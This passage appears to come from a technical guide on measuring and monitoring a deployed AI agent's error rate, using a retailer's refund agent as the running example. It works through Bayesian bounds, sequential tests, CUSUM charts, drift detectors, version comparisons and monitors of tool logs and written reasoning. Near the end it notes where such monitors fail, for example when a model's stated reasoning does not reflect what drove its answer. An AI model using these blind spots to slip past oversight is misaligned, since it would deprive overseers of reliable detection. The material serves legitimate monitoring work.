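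The same formula applies to refunds. Suppose the retailer is 90% confident that its agent's error rate is at most 0.1% and wants 95% confidence that it is below 1%. It needs 83 clean reviews, whereas the conventional method requires 299. If its initial confidence were 10%, it would need 569. No number of clean reviews will support a bound below 0.1%, because the retailer stated no belief about rates that low.

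After a single error, the worst case moves the 90% to the lowest error rate that the assessor considers possible, since an agent that good would hardly ever have made the error. If that floor is 0.01%, the retailer needs 539 reviews in total instead of 83. With a flat prior, it would need about 470. In Zhao and colleagues' example of a stricter safety claim after one death, the conservative method requires 3.9 billion miles and the flat prior 1.15 billion.

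*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much the number of tests required can depend on a prior's shape. To be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly, an assessor with a flat prior needs 4,602 tests without a failure. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assumes the worst case consistent with them, the requirement rises to 46,861. The additional tests, about 42,000, are needed because the assessor no longer assumes that probability is spread evenly within each range.

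### Looking at results as they arrive

The usual upper bound assumes a sample size fixed in advance. But managers with a dashboard tend to check it every week and stop sampling when the number is good enough. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) calls this a well-known form of "p-hacking".

Suppose the retailer wants 95% confidence that its agent's error rate is below 2%. A run of 149 reviews with no errors is enough. If reviewers find an error before then, the manager extends the sample to 236 reviews, which is enough if there is only one error. The required sample rises to 313 reviews for two errors, 386 for three and 456 for four. Each check is valid on its own, but an agent with a true error rate of exactly 2% has an 11.8% chance of passing at one of the five points, compared with 4.9% at 149 reviews alone. If the manager kept extending the sample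 indefinitely, the agent would eventually pass.

Some Bayesians consider this harmless, since the posterior depends on what reviewers found and not on why they stopped. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) argues that this reasoning can fail when the prior is a default or chosen for convenience, as it is in most practical uses of Bayesian hypothesis tests. A 95% posterior probability is right on average over agents whose error rates follow the prior. If the retailer's prior is flat but most agents of this kind have error rates near 2%, that average is of little use. With a flat prior, the manager's five stopping points would each come one review earlier, and the bad agent's chance of passing would be about the same.

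Abraham Wald's sequential test is designed for repeated checking. *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials* (2023) credits Wald's 1945 work with introducing inference that stays valid whenever the observer stops. The retailer chooses a good error rate, say 0.5%, and a bad one, say 2%. After each review, it updates the ratio of the results' probability under the bad rate to their probability under the good rate. Each correct decision multiplies the ratio by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985, and each error multiplies it by 0.02/0.005, or 4. To hold the risks of rejecting a good agent and accepting a bad one to about 5% each, the retailer rejects the agent when the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

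The test accepts the agent after 194 reviews with no errors, and each error adds about 91 correct decisions to that requirement. It rejects the agent if three errors occur within the first 82 reviews. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 320 reviews on average when the agent is good and 210 when it is bad. A fixed-size plan with the same risks needs 523 reviews and accepts the agent if they contain no more than five errors.

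Repeated looks do no damage because of how the ratio behaves when the agent is good. Its average multiplier is then

0.995 × (0.98/0.995) + 0.005 × 4 = 0.98 + 0.02 = 1.

The ratio therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1-in-19 chance of ever holding $19, no matter how often anyone counts the money.

Wald's test compares only two error rates. A *confidence sequence* provides a running upper bound that the manager can read at any time. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines it as a series of ranges that, with 95% probability, contain the true value at every sample size at once. One way to build it is to run a test like Wald's against every candidate error rate and discard each candidate whose ratio reaches 20. The test needs alternatives to compare each candidate with, and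 the retailer can take an average over a beta distribution. After n clean reviews, using Beta(1, 199), the ratio for a candidate p is

(199/(199 + n))/(1 − p)^n.

Setting this equal to 20 gives an upper bound of 1.5% after 250 clean reviews and 0.48% after 1,000. The conventional bounds, which are valid only if the results are checked once, are 1.2% and 0.30%. With the flat Beta(1, 1) in place of Beta(1, 199), the bounds would be 3.4% and 0.99%. A poor choice of beta distribution therefore widens the bound but preserves the 95% guarantee. A posterior has no such guarantee when its prior is bad.

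A version for finite pools suits a retailer auditing a month that has already closed. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) gives the example of an urn with 650 green balls and 350 red ones. After 61 draws, an observer who had checked the results after every draw could conclude with 95% confidence that most of the balls in the urn were green.

Human labels are the expensive part of any such test, so *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) combines cheap model scores with human verdicts obtained as needed. The method uses a pilot sample to measure how the scores relate to the verdicts. If no plan that uses the scores meets the method's safeguards, a person labels every item. All these tests assume that the error rate stays the same while the reviews accumulate, so detecting a change in that rate requires a different design.

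### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Suppose the retailer has 1,000 clean reviews of its agent when the supplier replaces the underlying model. Counting all 1,000 for the new version assumes nothing important changed, while discarding them assumes the old version is no guide at all. The *power prior*, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, is a compromise that raises the probability of the old results to a power w between 0 and 1 before combining it with the original prior. According to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026), N old observations then count for about w × N.

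With the flat prior and a weight of 0.2, the 1,000 clean reviews count as 200. The new version therefore starts from Beta(1, 201), and the upper bound rises from about 0.3% to 1.5%. The table shows how the weight affects what the retailer concludes from 250 reviews of the new version.

| Weight on the old reviews | Bound before any new reviews | Bound after 250 clean new reviews | Bound after 250 new reviews with 5 errors |
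|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.66% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.60% | 0.40% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0.30% | 0.24% | 0.84% |

The last column shows the danger of giving old reviews a high weight. Five errors in 250 is an error rate of 2%, but a retailer that gave the old reviews full weight would report 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.84%.

Choosing the weight is the hard part. One method gives w a prior of its own and lets the new data revise it. Pawel, Aust and Held (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, found that the weight can fall to 0 as data accumulate if the old and new results conflict, but never reaches 1 even if they agree perfectly. This fault is tolerable for safety purposes. However, there are no new data on the day of the change, when the retailer most needs a weight, so it has to set the first one by judgement, and a low one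 is safer.

Conservative Bayesian inference replaces the weight with a probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the old version of the car has driven the 69 million clean miles needed to support its claim. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, about 19 million if the assessor is 99% confident, and about 170 million at 80%. The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met an ambitious safety goal, but knows only that the new version is probably no worse.

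Their calculation also shows that a longer clean record for the old version can eventually increase the amount of testing the new one needs. In the worst case, the old version was nearly perfect and the update made it worse, and a very long clean record makes this case more probable relative to the others. With the power prior, by contrast, additional clean reviews of the old version always lower the bound.

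*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much to discount earlier evidence. In its example, the same vehicle moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. At that confidence, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count as much as about 120 clean summer ones, a weight of 0.12. The paper leaves changes to the software itself for later work. A new language model could change an agent's behaviour more than a new season changes driving conditions, so even a weight of 0.2 may be too high for a major replacement.

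Many new versions are repairs made after someone found an error. Salako and Muhammad cite a result by Littlewood and Wright that restarting the count from zero after a repair is less cautious than keeping the whole record, including the failure, and assuming that the repair changed nothing. Under that assumption and a flat prior, one failure raises the total number of tests required in their 46-demand example from 4,602 to 9,229.

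### When a review is worth its cost

To decide whether to keep reviewing, the retailer has to compare the price of a review with the loss it prevents. Let c be the cost of one review, L the loss from one error, and s the reviewer sensitivity, or the share of real errors that a reviewer catches. Checking a decision before it takes effect prevents an expected loss of s × p × L, so the review pays for itself when

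p > c/(s × L).

With a $5 review, a $500 error and 70% sensitivity, the threshold is 5/350, or about 1.4%. For errors that cost $5,000 it is about 0.14%, so the rule is more useful when the retailer applies it separately to each kind of refund. Reviewers also overturn some correct decisions. If they overturn 0.5% of correct decisions, at a cost of $100 each, the threshold for $500 errors rises from 1.4% to about 1.6%. If instead the review comes after payment and the retailer can recover only half of what it lost, the 1.4% threshold doubles to about 2.9%.

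This rule normally uses the posterior average as the error rate, because the expected loss is proportional to p. After 250 clean reviews, even the sceptical manager's average of 0.69% is well below the 1.4% threshold, so on cost alone the retailer should stop checking every ordinary refund. The same manager's upper bound of 1.63% is above the threshold, so a company that could not absorb a run of losses might reasonably use the bound instead and pay for the extra reviews as insurance.

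Within a group of similar decisions, the rule is to check either every decision or none. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, tested how an AI reviewer makes this choice. The reviewer could check figures that another model had extracted from company accounts. Its instructions stated the error rate, the cost of checking and the cost of missing an error. At those costs, checking every figure was worthwhile when the error rate was above 4.5%. In almost every review, the reviewer checked all the figures or none, and it switched from none to all close to that rate. The experiment did not test human reviewers.

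The rule counts only the errors that a review corrects, not what the retailer learns from it. For a deployer that needs to know when its error rate changes, a minimum level of random review is therefore worth paying for even below the threshold, where the rule sets review at zero.

Poor reviewers can justify either less review or more, depending on the deployer's goal. Under the cost rule, lowering reviewers' sensitivity from 70% to 50% raises the threshold to 2%, so fewer decisions justify a review. A deployer with a fixed reliability target has to review more. When *READY or Not* lowered the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80%, the average share of enterprise agents' cases sent to people rose by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies tested met the target only by sending every case to a person. Both calculations depend on reviewers' sensitivity, which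 few deployers will know without measuring it.

### Rare, severe errors

The refund agent might occasionally give a customer's home address to a stranger. Suppose the retailer wants 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions. The table shows how many reviews the retailer needs.

| Evidence and assumptions | Reviews needed |
|---|---|
| No prior knowledge, no errors found | 30,000 |
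| The same, with reviewers who catch 70% of such errors | 42,800 |
| No prior knowledge, one error found | 47,400 |
| 90% prior confidence in a rate below 1 in a million, no errors found | 7,500 |
| 10% prior confidence in a rate below 1 in a million, no errors found | 51,900 |

The last two rows use the conservative method. Completing 30,000 reviews would take ten years at 250 a month and cost $150,000 at $5 each. The supplier would probably replace the model several times before the reviews were finished, and each replacement would make the earlier evidence count for less. Even if the reviews showed a leak rate of no more than 1 in 10,000, a large operation could still have ten leaks each month among 100,000 refunds.

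Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion about aircraft and railway software in 1993. In one of their examples, the target is a median of a million hours before the first failure, but the tester can run the software for only 1,000 hours. To conclude that the software meets the target, the tester would essentially have to believe it before testing. The test adds almost nothing, so the argument for safety has to rest on whatever justified that prior belief.

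Strong prior confidence is hard to justify for a language model, but it may be justifiable for the software around it. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by ordinary means, such as one that brings a car to a stop. The retailer's payment system could use a short piece of conventional code to refuse any refund larger than the original order, whatever the agent proposes. If the agent has no access to customers' addresses, it cannot leak them. Such limits work only for harms that someone can describe in advance as a rule, so neither would prevent an unfair refusal, for example.

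A retailer could simulate 30,000 customer conversations overnight and have an automated grader score them. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but they say the limit is then doubt about the test itself, including whether the program that judges the results is trustworthy. For the retailer, the doubts are whether the simulated customers resemble real ones and whether the grader would recognise a leak. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea, which others had attributed to them, that no software can support a reliability claim stronger than some fixed number. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence its owners can collect.

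The detail reviewers record also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that show when software failed but not how. Their example is a monitor in a self-driving car that can miss a danger or brake for no reason. They found that even cautious use of such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Similarly, a review form with a single box for "error" would record a refund that was $2 too small and a leaked address as the same kind of failure.

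A deployer can also expand an agent's use in stages, so that less depends on the review evidence at any one time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new aircraft type, which may fly 100 million times or more over its life after perhaps 1,000 test flights. It argues that regulators need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, and that those months then supply the evidence for the next, larger stage. By the flat-prior formula, 1,000 clean reviews give 95% confidence that the next 50 or so decisions will all be right. A retailer could therefore release an agent's irreversible actions in small stages, with review before each expansion.

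### Errors that come in clusters

All the calculations so far treat errors as independent. Salako and Zhao list reasons why software failures cluster. The inputs may stay for a while in a region the software handles badly, or a first failure may corrupt the program's internal state and cause more failures. An agent could corrupt its state in this way by storing a mistaken note in its memory.

Their model has two quantities, the overall error rate x and the probability λ that one error is followed immediately by another. If λ equals x, errors are independent. The chance of seeing n right decisions in a row is

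(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n − 1).

Suppose an agent has an error rate of 1% and a reviewer reads 250 consecutive decisions. If errors are independent, the chance of finding none is 8%. If errors come in runs of ten on average (λ = 0.9), the chance is 77%, and the reviewer would need nearly 3,000 consecutive correct decisions, instead of 299, to rule out a 1% error rate with 95% confidence. Sampling at random from a whole month's decisions avoids this problem when estimating the error rate for that month.

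A deployer will rarely know λ. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) therefore lets the assessor state a degree of doubt about independence, for example a 5% probability that failures cluster, and take the worst case. As clean tests accumulate, confidence in the software first rises, much as it would with independent failures, then peaks and falls towards zero.

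Confidence falls even though nothing has gone wrong, because a long enough clean run is improbable if the software's true failure rate is low but not zero. Such a run remains likely if the tests are all alike and too easy, or if whoever judges the results is missing the failures. After enough clean tests, a problem with the tests or the judging becomes the better explanation, even if the assessor gave it only a 5% chance at the start. For the retailer, 20,000 refunds approved in a row by one reviewer are evidence about the reviewer as well as the agent.

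If the assessor can give some probability to the software having no faults at all, confidence levels off instead of collapsing. With a 70% prior probability of perfection, as in one of the examples in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, and a 5% probability of clustering, the ceiling is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.05), or about 93%, so no number of clean tests would take the assessor to 95%. A prior that high suits a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant, but nobody could claim it for an agent built on a language model.

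Finding a few isolated errors can even leave an assessor more confident than finding none, because it shows that failures don't always cluster and that the reviewer can recognise one. The retailer could get some of the same reassurance by slipping known errors into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch nearly all of them, inattentive review probably doesn't explain the clean record, though the sample might still consist of easy cases.

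## The theory of detecting a change in behaviour

A retailer whose agent has passed Wald's test still needs to know whether the error rate has risen since, and how soon its reviewers would notice. Two averages describe any method of detecting such a change. The *detection delay* is the average number of decisions, or the average time, between a change and the alarm. The *false-alarm interval* is the average number of reviewed decisions between alarms when nothing has changed.

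### Control charts

The *control chart*, which Shewhart described in 1931, began as a way to watch factory processes. The version for error rates, the p-chart, sorts reviews into groups of n and plots each group's share of errors. It raises an alarm when a point falls outside limits drawn around the baseline rate p0. *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*, a software manual, sets the default limits at three standard errors:

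p0 ± 3 × √(p0(1 − p0)/n).

Suppose the baseline is 1% and reviewers check 250 refunds a month. The chart's upper limit is then 2.9%, so it takes at least eight errors in one month to trigger an alarm. If the true error rate rises to 3%, each month has a 48% chance of triggering one, and the first alarm comes after about 525 reviews on average. Because the chart tests each month separately, six consecutive months with seven errors each would not trigger an alarm, even though together they would be overwhelming evidence of a change.

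The limits also rely on the normal curve, which fits rare errors badly. Under that curve, one group in 741 would exceed the upper limit by chance. At a 1% error rate, the actual figure is one in 249 for groups of 250 and one in 72 for groups of 50. In *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*, Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues call the p-chart ineffective when the error rate is small.

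### The CUSUM algorithm

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, carries evidence over from one review to the next. Its user chooses a baseline rate and a worse rate that would matter. For a rise from 1% to 3%, the rules are:

1. Start the sum at 0.
2. After an error, add ln(0.03/0.01) = ln 3, or about 1.099.
3. After a correct decision, add ln(0.97/0.99), or about −0.0204.
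4. If the sum falls below zero, set it back to zero.
5. Raise the alarm when the sum reaches 4.

The two weights are the logarithms of the multipliers that Wald's test uses for the same pair of rates. One error counts for as much as 54 correct decisions. The table shows a made-up run of reviews with six errors.

| Review at which an error turns up | Sum just before | Sum just after |
|---|---|---|
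| 40 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 95 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 110 | 0.81 | 1.91 |
| 150 | 1.12 | 2.21 |
| 162 | 1.99 | 3.09 |
| 170 | 2.95 | 4.04 (alarm) |

The error at review 40 has no effect on the alarm, because the next 54 decisions are correct and cancel it before another error occurs. In general, four errors within 23 reviews or five within 78 are enough to raise the alarm. Crowder's *An introduction to the Bernoulli CUSUM* describes similar designs in terms of a moving window, with two to four failures needed for a signal.

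Hospitals use the same method to monitor surgeons' results. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgical performance, explains that the sum may not go below zero because it would otherwise take longer to detect that a surgeon had deteriorated after a series of good results. At a 1% error rate, the sum falls by 0.0092 per review on average, so without the floor it would be near −46 after 5,000 reviews. If the error rate then rose to 3%, the sum would take about 3,800 more reviews to reach 4.

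### How long detection takes

At an error rate of 3%, the average step is

0.03 × 1.099 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.0132.

Dividing 4 by this gives about 300 reviews. That is slightly too long, because the floor at zero cancels some of the early downward steps. A standard approximation that allows for the floor is

(4 − 1 + e^(−4))/0.0132,

or about 230 reviews. This is slightly too short, because it supposes that the sum lands exactly on 4, while in practice the last error carries it past. Saccucci and colleagues use an exact method, which follows the probability of every value the sum can take. That kind of calculation gives about 260 reviews here.

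A deployer that reviews 5% of decisions at random reviews one in 20 on average, so the 230 to 300 reviews would take 4,600 to 6,000 decisions, with 5,200 as the best estimate. A retailer handling 100,000 refunds a month would make 5,200 decisions in about a day and a half. The agent would get about 156 of those refunds wrong, compared with 52 at the old rate.

The same exact method gives an average of about 7,950 reviews between false alarms. If the retailer reviews 5% of refunds, it would get a false alarm every 159,000 refunds on average, or about every seven weeks. The gaps are irregular, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a given month is nearly half.

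Moving the alarm level changes both figures. The rows for levels other than 4 are close approximations.

| Alarm level | Reviews to detect a rise to 3% | Decisions, at 5% review | False-alarm interval in reviews | The same for 100,000 refunds a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 185 | 3,700 | 2,650 | 16 days |
| 4 | 260 | 5,200 | 7,950 | 7 weeks |
| 5 | 335 | 6,700 | 22,500 | 4½ months |
| 6 | 410 | 8,200 | 62,000 | 1 year |

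Raising the level by one adds about 75 reviews to the delay but makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. For this retailer, moving from 4 to 5 would mean about 30 more wrong refunds for each real change, which seems worthwhile if every false alarm means pausing the agent. A small operation with 250 reviews a month might choose a lower level, because at level 4 it would take a month to detect the change and go nearly three years between false alarms.

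The CUSUM in the last row and the p-chart for groups of 250 have the same false-alarm interval, about 62,000 reviews, so comparing their detection times is fair. The p-chart takes about 525 reviews to detect the change, and the CUSUM takes about 410. Reynolds and Stoumbos, who proposed this version of the CUSUM in 1999, also found it substantially faster than a p-chart, and faster than a CUSUM applied to grouped results.

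### Setting up a CUSUM

Saccucci and colleagues cite a 1986 proof by Moustakides that a CUSUM is the best possible detector of a one-sided change. The proof applies to the change that the weights are set to detect. With weights set for 3% and an alarm at 4, a CUSUM takes about 110 reviews to detect a rise to 5%, but about 660 to detect a rise to 2%. A retailer that cares about the smaller rise should set the weights for it and accept a longer delay.

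An error in the baseline does more damage. Suppose the retailer found 10 errors in its first 1,000 reviews and set the baseline at 1%, but the true rate was 1.5% all along, which is quite compatible with that count. The false-alarm interval would fall from 7,950 reviews to about 1,600, and the staff would probably learn to ignore the alarm.

Saccucci and colleagues recommend starting the sum at half the alarm level at launch and after any repair, when trouble is most likely. They report that the chemical company DuPont used more than 100,000 CUSUM charts a day with such a head start. Starting the retailer's sum at 2 would reduce the time to detect a fault present at the outset from 260 reviews to about 175. The interval before the first false alarm would fall only to about 7,500 reviews.

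The surgical version adjusts for difficulty, since a surgeon who takes on sicker patients will lose more of them. If p is the expected error rate for one particular case and R is the increase in the odds that would matter, the weights are

ln(R/(1 − p + Rp)) after an error, and −ln(1 − p + Rp) after a correct decision.

For the refund agent that errs on 0.5% of ordinary returns and 5% of gift returns, with R = 3, a correct ordinary return lowers the sum by 0.010 and a correct gift return lowers it by 0.095. A January surge in gift returns raises the overall error rate but no longer pushes this sum upwards, because the weights already account for the higher error rate on gift returns. A retailer could run both charts. If only the plain chart signals, the likely cause is a change in the mix of requests.

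### Tests for continuous monitoring

The CUSUM's false-alarm interval is exact only if the reviews are independent and the error rate stays at the assumed baseline until the change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, still assume independence, but they let the live error rate vary and allow for uncertainty in the baseline. In their method, the deployer first computes an upper bound on the baseline error rate from a fixed set of labelled cases and chooses a tolerance, the increase it is willing to ignore. As live cases come in, it updates a lower bound on the average error rate since launch, using a confidence sequence. The alarm goes off when

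lower bound on the live rate > upper bound on the baseline + tolerance.

If each bound has 97.5% confidence, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks. This limit holds even if the error rate varies from case to case, as long as its running average stays within the tolerance, and even if labels arrive late or in batches.

This protection makes the test slower to react. After 10 errors in 1,000 baseline reviews, the upper bound on the baseline error rate is about 1.8%, so even with no tolerance, the live reviews have to show a rate above 1.8% before the test signals a change.

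The test is meant to raise an alarm only for harmful changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network to read clean handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones, with the alarm set for a 10% rise in errors. Motion blur and a zigzag line across the image did not consistently trigger the alarm. Shifting the digits did, although this is arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. A test for changes in the images alone could have flagged all three.

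The average since launch is slow to reflect a change when the agent has a long good record. If the agent ran at 1% for 10,000 reviews and then moved to 3%, the average would take another 10,000 reviews to reach 2%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests an average over all the steps so far, so it has the same weakness. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe Lorden's remedy, which is to start a new test at every review and signal when any of the tests does. The guarantee then becomes an average of at least 1/δ reviews between false alarms, where δ is each test's false-alarm chance. At the customary 5%, that is only 20 reviews, so each test has to be far stricter. For a related procedure, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay is shorter when the error rate rises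 by more.

### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) turn this idea into a general method in *E-detectors*. An e-detector is a running score M that is never negative. If nothing has changed, the average score at the time of stopping is no larger than the average number of observations made by then, whatever stopping rule is used. Suppose the alarm goes off when M reaches 1/α. The score at the alarm is then at least 1/α, so the average number of observations before a false alarm is also at least 1/α.

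The CUSUM fits the recipe once its sum becomes a product. After each review, the score becomes

M = L × max(previous M, 1),

where L is 3 for an error and 0.97/0.99 for a correct decision. Like the multiplier in Wald's test, L averages 1 at the baseline error rate, and it averages less at lower rates. The guarantee therefore holds for any error rate up to 1%, even one that keeps moving. Decisions may depend on one another, provided that the chance of an error at each review, given everything before it, never exceeds 1%. A cluster of errors from one mislabelled product could still break that condition.

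The guarantee is weak compared with the exact calculation. An alarm at a sum of 4 corresponds to M = e^4, which guarantees an interval of only 55 reviews, while the true interval under the simple assumptions is about 7,950. To get 8,000 from the theorem alone, the retailer would have to set the alarm near 9, and detecting a rise to 3% would take about 640 reviews instead of 260. Where nobody can calculate the exact interval, Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts form,

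M = L × (previous M + 1).

This score is always at least as high as the CUSUM's, so at the same threshold it raises an alarm as early or earlier, with the same guarantee. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector. A retailer unsure what size of rise to expect could average three, tuned to 2%, 3% and 5%.

Shin and colleagues applied their detector to the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose scoring margins follow no simple formula and vary from season to season. They defined the poor state as an average margin of −1 point or worse and the improved state as better than +1. They assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points, and set the false-alarm interval to at least 1,000 games. The detector signalled during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. The test was retrospective and the team's improvement was already well known, but it shows that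 the method can work without a model of the data. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies related tests within a single task, to an agent's steps as it takes them.

All these methods rely on human verdicts, so they can track only the errors that reviewers find. If the true error rate rises from 1% to 2.3% while reviewer sensitivity falls from 70% to 30%, reviewers will keep finding errors in about 0.7% of decisions and no chart will show the change.

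### Comparing inputs

According to *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023), true labels are usually missing when a detector has to decide, so it must rely on inputs alone. The advantage of using inputs is that software can examine all 100,000 refund requests in a month, while people may review only 5,000 of the decisions.

The *population stability index* compares how requests divide among categories in two periods. If category i had a share of b in the baseline and a now, it contributes (a − b) × ln(a/b), and the index is the sum over categories. When gift returns grow from 4% to 30% of requests, the index is

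0.26 × ln(0.30/0.04) + (−0.26) × ln(0.70/0.96) = 0.61.

By a common rule of thumb, an index above 0.25 indicates a large shift. The index would be 0.61 whether the agent handles gift returns badly or perfectly. If instead the retailer shortens its returns window and the agent keeps applying the old one, the index can stay at zero while errors increase.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits a numerical feature such as the refund amount. It compares the share of requests at or below each amount in the two periods and takes the largest gap. With 100,000 requests in each of two months, a gap of 0.6 percentage points is statistically significant at the 5% level. A small price rise could produce a gap of that size, so a deployer with many requests also needs to decide how large a gap must be to matter.

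Both methods test one feature at a time, so they can miss a change in how features combine. For example, expensive items and new customers may each be as common as before but now occur together. Kernel tests can detect this because they measure similarity between whole requests, often after a model has turned the text into a list of numbers. The test takes the average similarity within each period, adds the two averages, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the periods. A result well above zero means the periods differ. Seasonal greetings or a redesigned web form could also produce such a result, and, like the other two methods, the test cannot detect a new returns policy.

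Deployers can run the same comparisons on outputs, such as the share of refund requests the agent approves. This catches an agent that suddenly refuses twice as many requests, but misses one that makes equal numbers of new wrongful payments and new wrongful refusals, leaving the approval rate unchanged. It also flags an agent that correctly refuses a wave of fraudulent claims.

### Predicting errors without labels

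In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) try to separate harmful input changes from harmless ones. They train a second model on labelled past cases to predict the main model's error on each case. They choose a cut-off for the predicted error so that most cases above it have large actual errors. In live use, they track the share of cases above the cut-off and raise an alarm when a confidence sequence shows that the share has risen.

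The predictor can be useful even if it predicts errors poorly, because it only has to rank risky cases above safe ones. In experiments on four datasets with artificial shifts, the predictors explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors. The method still detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Monitoring the average predicted error detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false.

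The method did less well on natural shifts. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model for each US state on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Monitoring the average detected 1% of the harmful shifts. The method is clearly better than the alternative they tested, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that no harmful shift has occurred.

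Its false-alarm guarantee also assumes that the share of cases the predictor wrongly flags as errors does not rise, which nobody can check without labels. Suppose the retailer fixes the agent's handling of gift returns in December. A predictor trained in November will keep flagging gift returns, and as they grow to 30% of requests it will raise an alarm about errors that no longer happen. With the new returns window, the method instead misses real errors, because the requests look the same and the predicted errors therefore don't change.

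### Comparing successive versions

When the deployer knows that a new version is coming, it can run stored requests through both versions with payments switched off. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a drift statistic for this purpose:

D = the probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request.

An outcome here is a type of response, such as answering, declining to answer, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. Suppose the two versions differ on 40 of 1,000 stored refund requests, so D is about 4%. If the outcome alone determines whether a decision is right, the two versions' error rates on the 1,000 requests can differ by at most four percentage points. Reviewers can then find the difference by reading only the 40 disagreements, instead of 1,000 decisions from each version. If the new version is wrong and the old one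 right in 25 of them, and the reverse is true in 10, the error rate has risen by 1.5 percentage points.

Abbas and colleagues point out that improvements raise D as much as faults do. They note that D does not detect any change in content when the type of outcome stays the same, so a new version that pays the right customers the wrong amounts would score zero. They recommend also scoring correctness and testing each update on both fresh cases and the stored set. Stored requests would not contain, for example, a type of fraud that began last week.

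Randomness in the agent also causes disagreements, so a deployer should run the old version twice on the same requests and measure how often the two runs disagree. If they disagree in 3% of cases, a disagreement rate D of 4% between the old and new versions is only weak evidence that behaviour has changed.

### Watching tool use and stated reasoning

An agent's logs record which tools it called and in what order, so the retailer might track how often the agent pays a refund without first opening the returns policy. Because the log covers every refund, a CUSUM on this event needs no sampling. If the share of such refunds rose from 1% to 3%, the alarm would come after about 260 refunds, or two hours. Detecting the same rise in errors by reviewing 5% of refunds would take 5,200 refunds. The chart would not detect an agent that opens the policy but misreads it, and it would raise a false alarm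 if a new version got the policy text some other way.

Some monitors also track the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) gives the example of an agent that continues to approve 73% of credit applications but for different reasons, which an attacker could exploit. Tests on the agent's outputs would not detect this change. The paper's method turns each piece of written reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages these lists over an approved baseline set. The drift score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between that average and the average for the latest 100 cases, so a score of 0 means the two averages point in the same direction.

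The threshold should reflect how much the score varies by chance between samples of the sizes used in the live comparison. For the riskiest agents, that comparison is between a baseline of 500 cases and a live sample of 100. The noise in the score grows with 1/n for each average, so the live comparison gives 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. Comparing two halves of the baseline gives only 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008, so a threshold based on the halves is too low. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, it flagged about 90% of unchanged agents in the riskiest class, when the target was 5%. Drawing samples of 500 and 100 from the baseline instead fixed the problem.

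With the corrected threshold, the monitor passed all 10 unchanged agents in the simulation and flagged all 7 altered ones. The simulation used random numbers in place of reasoning, and the alteration was large, so the result confirms the arithmetic but is weak evidence about real agents. Narayanan and Nagaraj also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, in which case the answer can change for reasons that never appear in the text. The monitor can also miss a fault that affects one case in 50, because such a fault hardly changes the average. A sound but unfamiliar argument can trigger a false alarm. A new model from the supplier can make the baseline meaningless, and Narayanan and Nagaraj would then suspend the agent until it has a new baseline.

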